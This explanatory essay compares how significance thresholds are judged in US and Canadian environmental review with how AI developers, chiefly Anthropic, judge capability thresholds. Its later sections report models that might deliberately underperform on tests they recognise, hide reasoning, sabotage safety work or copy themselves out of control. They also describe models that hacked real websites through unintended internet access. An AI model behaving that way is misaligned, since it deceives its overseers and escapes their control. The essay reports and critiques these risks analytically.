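NEPA applies when a federal agency builds, funds or permits something. The law has three levels of study, described in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on NEPA. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as resurfacing a road, and needs very little paperwork. For other actions, the agency writes a short study, called an environmental assessment, if it expects no significant effects or is unsure. If it expects significant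 effects, it must write an environmental impact statement, which examines them in detail and compares the project with alternatives.

The short study is officially called an "environmental assessment", although people also use that term for the whole process. Snowden, in *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA*, describes the study as a miniature impact statement, after which the agency either writes a full statement or signs a finding of no significant impact and explains why a full statement is not necessary.

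The Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that categorical exclusions make up about 95% of reviews and environmental impact statements less than 1%, according to a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Most projects that get any study therefore get only an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full statement.

Under NEPA, an agency that finds significant effects only has to study them before it may approve the project. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", and that an agency may decide that a project's other benefits outweigh the environmental harm. Other laws, such as those protecting endangered species, can still forbid a project.

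The line between "significant" and "not significant" therefore works like the lower of Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for doctors, below which further testing is not worthwhile. A wrong finding of no significant impact is not itself a false go, but it removes the study that might have exposed one. The agency also has a stake in the finding, because a full statement can add years of work to a project it may already want to approve.

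Snowden imagines a forest plan that would bring back wolves. The Forest Service concludes from a short study that the wolves might harm endangered species, but that nobody knows how much. The agency then proposes to sign a finding of no significant impact without further research. That would put the burden of proof on the endangered species, since the finding would rest on a lack of evidence rather than evidence of safety.

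### Findings that rest on promised mitigation

An agency can also reach a finding of no significant impact by counting mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the harm or make up for it. Suppose a highway would destroy ten hectares of wetland, which the agency considers a significant loss. If the builder promises to create ten hectares of wetland elsewhere, the agency can treat the loss as offset and skip the full environmental impact statement. The finding is then reliable only if the promised wetland gets built and supports the same plants and animals.

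In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that an environmental impact statement must discuss mitigation but that NEPA does not require anyone to carry it out. Readers of a full statement can at least see how much harm to expect if the mitigation fails. When an agency relies on promised mitigation in a short environmental assessment, that promise is the reason it does not write a fuller account of the harm.

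In 2024 the Council on Environmental Quality began requiring a monitoring and compliance plan whenever a finding of no significant impact relied on mitigation, but the requirement lasted less than a year.

### Changes to the American rules since 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality had issued regulations for the whole government since 1978. Agencies were to judge significance by an effect's "context" (its setting) and "intensity" (its severity), and the council listed ten factors for judging intensity. Doub (2014) points out in *Uses of Tiered Significance Levels in NEPA Documents* that the council gave no numbers for any of these factors. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the regulations, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. It withdrew the regulations effective 11 April 2025 and made the withdrawal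 final in January 2026.

Each agency now follows its own procedures, many of which date from the summer of 2025, and agencies are still revising them. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes" to its procedures (Guillén, 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

The Supreme Court also made findings harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal rail regulator had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval because it found that the statement had not properly examined the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the regulator did not have to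 study the effects of separate projects. It called its decision a "course correction" and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference".

The Court added that a project need not lose its approval over a defective statement unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to refuse. This resembles the earlier principle that a test is worth running only if it can change the decision. But an agency that wants to approve a project can nearly always claim that more study would have made no difference, and judges now have less room to reject that claim.

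Congress passed a further rewrite of NEPA on 1 December 2026, which the White House celebrated in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted for the bill and that Trump was expected to sign it. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical memo on an earlier version, describes more exclusions, a narrower definition of the federal actions that NEPA covers, and a cut in the time allowed for filing a lawsuit from six years to 150 days. The Senate then amended the bill. The Senate ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* lists a change that lets an agency reuse an analysis that a federal agency wrote for a different but similar project. Reuse saves time if the sites are alike, but somebody has to check that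 they are.

### From several criteria to one word

The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's 2018 technical guidance on determining whether a designated project is likely to cause significant harm clearly sets out the steps from measurements to a verdict. Assessors first choose "valued components", the parts of the environment that matter to scientists or the public, such as a fish population or a place where people gather medicinal plants. They predict the project's effect on each component and subtract whatever they expect mitigation to prevent. They then ask whether the remaining effect is adverse, significant and likely.

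The guidance gives six criteria for judging whether an effect is significant:

- magnitude, or how large the change is;
- geographic extent, or how much ground or water it covers;
- timing, such as whether it falls in the spawning season;
- frequency, or how often it happens;
- duration, or how long it lasts;
- reversibility, or whether the component can recover.

Assessors also consider the context, for example whether anyone depends on the fish.

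These criteria describe an effect but don't determine whether it is acceptable. In *The significance spectrum and EIA significance determinations* (2015), Ehrlich and Ross suggest that a biologist asked whether a change they have predicted is acceptable should reply that this is not strictly a scientific question. Whoever makes the finding has to choose a threshold for each component, weigh the evidence to decide which side of it the effect falls on, and then decide whether mitigation could make an unacceptable effect acceptable. Choosing the threshold requires the same kind of value judgement as choosing L, the loss from a wrong yes.

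Treating likelihood as a separate question can hide serious risks. An effect counts under the Canadian test only if it is both significant and likely, so a 5% chance of wiping out a salmon run might not count. *Lessons from an International Initiative to Set and Share Good Practice* cites Ehrlich and Ross for the view that even an unlikely effect can be unacceptable if it is severe enough. In one example from the Canadian guidance, assessors avoid this problem by assuming that harm to a caribou herd is 100% likely, because the science is uncertain and the herd matters so much to the Indigenous group that hunts it.

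### One effect in a scoring matrix

Many assessors use a matrix, a table in which they score each criterion and add up the scores to judge whether an effect is significant. In the Canadian guidance's example, a project would alter fish habitat, and the effect is significant if the total is 16 or more. The last column below shows the result of two different choices by the assessor.

| Criterion | Predicted effect | Score in the guidance | Score after two changes |
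|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Species not important to fishers or Indigenous groups | 0 | 0 |
| Magnitude and extent | About 25% of important habitat in the study area altered | 5 | 10 |
| Timing | Reaches the spawning season | 3 | 3 |
| Duration | From construction to closure | 2 | 2 |
| Frequency | Once | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | Expected to reverse after closure | 0 | 1 or more |
| **Total** | | **10, not significant** | **16 or more, significant** |

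One of the changes is to the study area. Suppose the project alters 25 hectares of habitat and the study area contains 100, which gives the 25% in the example. If the assessor draws a tighter boundary that contains only 60 hectares, the same damage comes to 42%. Anything over 40% scores 10 instead of 5, so the total rises to 15. If the assessor draws a wider boundary that contains 130 hectares, the damage comes to 19%, which scores 0, and the total falls to 5, or "negligible".

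The other change is to the reversibility score. Under the guidance, this score is zero because the assessors expect the habitat to recover after closure. An assessor who doubted this would give it at least one point, which is enough to make the effect significant under the tighter boundary. Both choices are reasonable, and neither changes how many hectares the project would alter.

The matrix could also rate an effect "not significant" even if a project altered all of the important habitat in the study area. The magnitude score would still be 10, and with the other scores in the example unchanged, the total would be 15. This result is a good reason to follow the guidance's advice against using one standard scoring system for every component.

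Study boundaries cause the same difficulty even when no matrix is used. *Assessing Significance in Impact Assessment of Projects*, a guide from the professional association IAIA, gives the example of a mine that takes over land where deer live. The loss may be significant to people who hunt beside the mine but not across a region with plenty of deer. A decision maker who is told that an impact is "significant" or "not significant" therefore also needs to know which area that refers to.

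### Ten assessments in British Columbia

*The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (2018) tested whether numerical limits constrain judgements of significance. The researchers examined ten recent assessments of projects in British Columbia, including the Northern Gateway oil pipeline. They recorded how the assessors had judged significance, whether they had used numerical thresholds, whether predicted effects exceeded those thresholds, and what the assessors then concluded.

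Assessors relied mostly on reasoned argument and used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the valued components. They very rarely found an effect significant. Some predicted effects exceeded a threshold, but the assessors judged all of these not significant.

Their reasons, often combined, were that the excess would be brief or would affect only a small area, that the environment was already over the limit before the project began, and that the model was uncertain. In some cases the assessors replaced the threshold with a less strict one.

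Some of these reasons can be sound. Dust that exceeds a limit on two days a year beside a mine's fence may not matter much. The argument that a limit has already been exceeded is more troubling, because the developer of every later project can use it too. If the limit for a pollutant is 10 units and a river already carries 11, the developer of a mine that adds 0.5 can call its contribution small. The developers of nine more such mines can say the same, and together the ten mines raise the river's load to 16. Model uncertainty is a weak reason for a lower rating, since the true effect could just as easily be worse than predicted.

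The researchers concluded that governments should require clear and defensible findings, make their own thresholds legally enforceable, and involve the public more in deciding what is significant. In UBC's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, two of them link the results to the fact that the company proposing a project usually hires the consultants who assess it. Kai Chan, one of the two, wants regulators to choose the consultants and companies to keep paying for them.

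Hegmann (2019) published a critique of the study. In *Response to critique of "The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment"*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2019) list Hegmann's objections that the study defamed practitioners, ignored the complexity of their work, treated assessment as purely a science, and overlooked regulators' independent review. They replied that the conflict of interest lies in the institutions and does not imply that consultants are corrupt. They also argued that complexity could not explain why every exceeded threshold led to the same verdict.

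To examine how independent the regulators' reviews were, researchers compared the companies' findings with the regulators' final ones and found that 93–95% were identical. This suggests, but does not prove, that regulators depend heavily on the companies' reports. Canadian regulators tell a company in advance what its assessment must cover and can ask for more information afterwards, so they may have influenced some findings before the company settled on them. The uniform verdict on exceeded thresholds is stronger evidence of bias, although it comes from only ten assessments in one province.

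### Who writes assessments, and how accurate they are

The same pattern appears in a larger sample. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) covers 68 statements from parts of seven countries, including Brazil, Australia and New Zealand. The median statement reported two significant effects from the project itself and none from its combination with other projects. Of the 68 statements, 69% did not clearly describe how they defined significance. By the time of the study, governments had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, with the rest undecided.

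Few significant effects could mean that the system works, because companies may drop or redesign their worst projects before anyone writes a statement. Singh and colleagues accept this possibility, but their findings on mitigation make it hard to be confident. About a fifth of the statements rated effects both before and after mitigation. These contained 447 significant effects with proposed mitigation, of which 425 were rated as not significant afterwards. None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. If mitigation failed for just one in five of the 425, 85 more effects would be significant, almost four times the 22 that the statements reported.

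Such promises can be checked directly at mines. Water that runs through broken rock can turn acid and carry metals into rivers for decades or centuries. Nine mining statements in the sample dealt with this risk, but only one covered a long enough period. Most stopped within four years of the mine's closure. In a 2006 study for the campaign group Earthworks, James Kuipers, Ann Maest and colleagues compared predictions with later measurements at 25 American mines. Pollution from 19 of the mines had broken water quality standards, and at 16 the mitigation meant to prevent this had failed. The 25 were not a random sample, so the failure rate for all mines could be lower.

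In an earlier audit of Australian impact statements, published in 1991, the ecologist Ralf Buckley checked the predictions that were precise enough to test. Their average accuracy was 44%, but only 33% where the real effect was worse than predicted. He could not check the vaguer predictions, which is a reason for decision makers to ask for numbers even when the numbers will often be wrong.

Even with better predictions, assessors could still misjudge whether impacts are significant. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a study of assessments in India, found that evaluating significance was the weakest stage overall.

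Countries differ in how they separate the writer of an assessment from the applicant. In the Netherlands, regulators can call on independent experts to review an assessment. Jackie Lerner, one of the British Columbia researchers, also pointed to the United States, where she said people at arm's length from the company had to do the work. That contrast has weakened since 2023, when NEPA began requiring agencies to let companies prepare their own assessments and impact statements under agency supervision.

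### Canada's separate decision on whether harm is justified

The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012 divided the federal decision in two. The environment minister read the assessment and decided whether the project was likely to cause significant adverse effects after mitigation. If so, the cabinet decided whether those effects were "justified in the circumstances". In terms of the simple decision rule, the minister judged the probability and size of the harm, and the cabinet weighed that harm against B, the gain from going ahead.

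The minister had less reason to play down a project's harm in order to approve it, because the cabinet could acknowledge the harm and still say yes. But companies still had good reason to prefer a finding of no significant effects, since a project with that finding never went to the cabinet.

Pacific NorthWest LNG went through both steps. The Malaysian oil company Petronas and its partners wanted to build a terminal near Prince Rupert in British Columbia to export liquefied natural gas to Asia. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Pacific NorthWest LNG*, the project needed assessments under both federal and provincial law. In 2016 the federal assessment found that the project was likely to cause significant environmental harm through its greenhouse gas emissions and significant harm to harbour porpoises. It also found that mitigation would prevent significant harm to young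 salmon on Flora Bank, an underwater eelgrass bed next to the site. More than 100 scientists had criticized a draft, mainly for its treatment of the salmon.

In September 2016 the cabinet decided that the significant effects were justified. It attached 190 conditions, including a limit of 4.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The government thus openly accepted the serious harm it expected to porpoises and the climate. The dispute over salmon was much less visible, because the cabinet did not have to justify any harm to them after the finding of no significant effect. Petronas cancelled the project in July 2017, citing market conditions.

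The cabinet sometimes refused to approve a project. In February 2014, it decided that the significant effects of New Prosperity, a proposed gold and copper mine in British Columbia, were not justified. But the 2012 Act did not require the cabinet to publish its reasons, so outsiders could not tell how much harm it would accept for a given benefit.

The Impact Assessment Act replaced the 2012 Act in 2019. It merged the two steps into a single decision on whether a project's effects were in the public interest, listed factors the decision had to cover, and required published reasons. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada concluded that much of the new scheme went beyond federal powers. The opinion raised a question about how large an effect must be before it matters under the Act, which Olszynski (2024) calls a thorny issue in *Triviality and Significance of Federal Environmental Effects*.

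Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to restore the two steps. The minister must now decide whether adverse effects in areas of federal responsibility are likely to be significant "to some extent", and to what extent. If they are, the minister or the cabinet decides whether they are justified in the public interest. Trivial effects no longer count. The cabinet therefore learns both whether the effects are significant and how significant they are, and it still has to give reasons.

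The Building Canada Act of June 2025 reverses this order for projects that the cabinet lists as being in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the law treats the findings needed for its federal permits as already made in its favour. Officials can still set conditions, but they can no longer refuse a project because of those findings.

### Fixed numbers or reasoned judgement

Supporters of fixed thresholds want limits that people under pressure cannot change. Doub describes an example from a recovery plan for the piping plover, a small shorebird protected under the Endangered Species Act. Recovery requires at least 2,000 breeding pairs across four populations and a five-year average of 1.5 chicks per pair surviving long enough to fly. Anyone with the counts can check whether the birds have met these criteria. The British Columbia researchers want governments to make their thresholds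 enforceable because an assessor could not easily explain away a threshold like this if it had legal force.

The main difficulty is that most components have no such number. There is no agreed limit for the loss of a burial ground, and a limit that suits one river may be wrong for another. Robert Gibson, a Canadian scholar of environmental assessment whom Ehrlich and Ross cite, prefers context-specific choices made through a fair process to thresholds set in advance. A project can also meet every official limit and still do serious harm that no limit covers, much as the Challenger launch met criteria that did not include the temperature of the joints. These are good reasons not to rely only on numbers, but they don't justify ignoring a number that exists.

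Ehrlich and Ross defend judgement by comparing it to a court, where judges also use informed judgement to choose between two verdicts and society trusts them with some of its most important decisions. Judgement does not have to be arbitrary if it follows the evidence and comes with reasons. The comparison depends, however, on the judge being independent and hearing from both sides. Ehrlich and Ross specify that they mean the government official who makes the finding, not the company's consultants. But if that official reaches the same finding as the consultants more than nine times in ten, the official may have little independence in practice.

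The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ehrlich and Ross, who defend the use of judgement, think that an effect that breaks a government standard should count as significant, and that an effect within the standard may still be significant for other reasons. Under that rule, a numerical threshold could raise a rating but never lower one. The assessors in British Columbia broke this rule when they used judgement to rate effects that exceeded thresholds as not significant, at least where the thresholds were official.

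Both sides could also report more than two classes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates effects as SMALL if they are barely noticeable, MODERATE if they noticeably alter a resource, and LARGE if they destabilize it. Doub, who worked there, admits that these words are as subjective as "significant", but they show more clearly how far an effect is from the threshold of significance. For a proposed reactor in Texas, reviewers rated the effects on land plants and animals as SMALL to MODERATE. They explained that the effects would be MODERATE only if a power line crossed habitat suitable for two protected bird species, so a decision maker could see which route would keep them SMALL.

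## How AI companies decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers test whether it could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. Each developer sets out its thresholds and procedures in a safety framework. The developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the release and also runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides whether to go ahead. Governments have mostly left that decision to the companies, although the US government restricted two released models in 2026.

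### From a feared harm to an executive's decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fears that someone without specialist training could use a model to kill a very large number of people. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a qualitative threshold for this risk, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.

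Nobody can test directly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so testers use proxy measures. They ask the model hard questions about virology, or measure how much it improves volunteers' written plans for an attack. They also decide what score would rule out the dangerous capability. Specialists then write up the results with a recommendation, and senior executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

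Information can be lost or distorted at every step. The word "significantly" in a threshold doesn't specify an amount, so the testers have to choose one. A high score may exaggerate the danger, because building a weapon takes laboratory skill that writing a good plan does not. A low score may understate the danger if the testers did not bring out the model's full abilities.

The scores are also much better evidence of safety than of danger. Developers rely heavily on rule-out tests, which are easy enough that failing one is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Passing one proves little, since a model may answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a real attacker. As models improve and start to pass these tests, developers lose their evidence of safety well before they have evidence of danger. Most of the difficult decisions of 2025 and 2026 were about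 models for which developers had neither.

### Who decides, and what happens in doubt

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a report and collect criticism from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff | The teams that test the model and plan its safeguards |
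| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | Internal governance bodies, such as safety councils |
| What happens in doubt | No general rule. Until February 2026 staff had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold | The advisory group can recommend treating the model as over the threshold | An alert score, set below the threshold, starts a response before anyone is sure that the model has crossed |

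All three companies make the decision internally. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust get a vote only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers are already creating. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

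The last row probably matters most, because it sets the burden of proof. OpenAI was cautious in July 2025, when it applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google did much the same a few weeks later with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached an alert score. But a company that has discretion to treat an uncertain result as crossing the threshold can also decide not to treat it that way.

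### Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold

Anthropic was the first of the three to face such a case. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous exchanges about weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

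In one small trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4 multiplied the average score by about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

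Opus 4's factor of 2.5 was below the 2.8 threshold, but the gap was tiny compared with the uncertainty. If both averages were off by their full stated margins in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds. The company judged the result too close to rule out the danger. It kept the ordinary safeguards for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.7 in the same trial.

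The rule for weighing B against L helps explain why this was a good decision on the evidence. Anthropic was choosing whether to release Opus 4 with or without the safeguards, rather than whether to release it at all. If it applied them needlessly, it would spend some money and frustrate some biologists by blocking their harmless questions. If it wrongly left them off, many people might die. That harm is so much greater that even a small probability of it justifies the safeguards. It is much harder to know what the company would have done if the only safe option had been not to release the model.

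The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the safeguards' blocking classifiers did not run on conversations by Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. Contractors are less worrying than the general public, but anyone who read in 2025 that Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 would have assumed the filters covered them.

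### The research threshold and the staff survey

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that can do AI research. The fear is that such models would speed up AI development so much that dangerous abilities would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. From March 2025, the policy divided this threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2025) determined that Opus 4 had not reached it.

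By February 2026, most of the automated tests for this threshold no longer helped to rule the ability out. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic reported its test results and wrote that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the result can't distinguish it from a much more capable model.

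Anthropic asked 16 of its own staff whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so, and concluded that the model had not crossed the capability threshold.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the version of this argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if 16 people had actually said no, about 17% of similar staff could still think the model could do the job, at the 95% confidence level.

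A bigger sample would fix only part of this, because METR has found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those programmers overrated the AI, so the trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated Opus 4.6, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Anthropic's staff also had a stake in the answer because their employer wanted to release the model.

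METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on the absence of any reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion from an argument that did not support it, and readers who saw only the conclusion could not have known that the argument was inadequate.

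The same kind of doubt thus led Anthropic to opposite decisions. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. In February 2026, its tests could not rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, but it found other evidence and declared the model below it. To its credit, Anthropic also wrote a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, the kind of analysis it had expected to need only for models over the threshold.

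Companies could rely on earlier decisions when making later ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Reusing earlier decisions is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake about the strongest model then carries over to the weaker ones.

### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy has no such general commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and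 Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide list on its own.

Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the reason, since the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also found that listing required safeguards years in advance was too rigid, and now prefers to ask for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

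The argument about competitors is serious, but any developer can make it, including the one the others are worried about. If each developer accepts a risk because its rivals are taking the same risk, nobody has decided that the total risk is acceptable. The assessors in British Columbia used a similar argument when a river was already over its pollution limit. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before keeping it had harmed the company.

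In return, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Each report must state how much risk remains after the safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who are well placed to object if the public version is misleading. Outsiders get far more information than they did under the old policy, but they have less to hold the company to.

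Anthropic's policy still includes one narrow commitment to delay. If the company has, or is about to have, a model over the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are worse than theirs. Anthropic says in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

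### Two thresholds reworded, and one met

The rewrite dropped the entry-level researcher as a marker. In the July 2026 version, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up.

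Doubling the pace of progress is a high standard because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, since research also depends on computing power and the time experiments take.

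A revision on 8 July 2026 specified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because the easy ideas had run out, and AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools would be doubling the pace of research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic argues that the trend could well continue without accelerating in this case, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but it means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress, with all the opportunities for sabotage that this gives the AI, and still be below the threshold.

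The other rewording came on 26 May and concerned new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a well-resourced team develop one. The new threshold is whether the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said it made the change to match the feared scenario more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out every other way a model could help. For example, a model that made an existing specialist ten times faster would clearly be a significant help but might not substitute for anyone.

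In August 2026 Anthropic still judged that it had not met the research threshold, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company compared Model 2, an unreleased system, with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest released model. Model 2 was ahead by about a month of normal progress on a general capability index. But on a test of how far a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Mowshowitz notes, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which looks like a much bigger step. He suspects that the company built Model 2 for internal research and did not try to improve its general skills. If so, the research test is the better guide to this threshold.

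Three months later, on 10 November, Anthropic changed its answer. It was about to sell shares to the public, and it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and how fast its work was advancing, not on what its current models had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, though either statement would confuse someone who had not read the other.

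Little happens automatically when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, closely monitor everything its staff and models do in AI development, and produce Risk Reports that at least one independent expert reviews. It does not have to stop or slow down unless narrow conditions about competitors apply.

### What "low" rests on in the August 2026 Risk Report

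Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the risk that a model might deliberately cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

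The rating comes from an argument built on eight numbered claims. Anthropic uses the word "misalignment" for internal processes in a model that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. It divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that appear only in certain situations. For each kind, the risk is

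probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The formula is true by definition, and Anthropic does not put numbers into it. Everything depends on the reasons for calling each term small.

The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives the evidence for Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but the cases were not catastrophic, and the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task rather than pursuing aims of their own. The company has also seen no sign of misbehaviour that a model tried to hide.

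That last observation counts as evidence only if the company would have noticed. The argument that it would have relies on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests where they have to reason without writing the reasoning down, keep something out of their written reasoning, disguise an action, or misbehave only on selected occasions.

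Relying on those tests in turn means assuming that the models did their best. A model that recognized a test could fail on purpose, and a model with strong covert capabilities would be most likely to succeed at this. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes. It also has some evidence from methods that look inside the models, which Mowshowitz finds somewhat reassuring.

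Two disclosures elsewhere in the report weaken the argument. Anthropic had accidentally let its training process reward or punish models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which could teach them to leave things out. Models also had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records, even though the models were apparently not hiding what they did. The absence of any sign of hidden misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

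Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, in which case each protection fails half the time. The risk becomes 0.05 × 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 7 in 1,000, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that one shared assumption is wrong.

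The claims on their own supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic raised it to "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. That was prudent, but Anthropic attached no number to either rating, so a reader cannot tell how large an allowance it made. The report includes Claude's own critique of the argument, which objected, among other things, that Anthropic may have trained the model in ways that inflate its results on the company's alignment tests.

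### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Critics of safety frameworks say that companies change their thresholds whenever a model gets close. Mowshowitz expects companies to do this if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. He objects that a commitment is worth little if it binds a company only when the company already agrees with it.

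Anthropic replies, in effect, that it set its early thresholds before anyone understood the dangers, and that keeping a bad threshold helps nobody. Its record of changes to the policy contains some evidence for both sides.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
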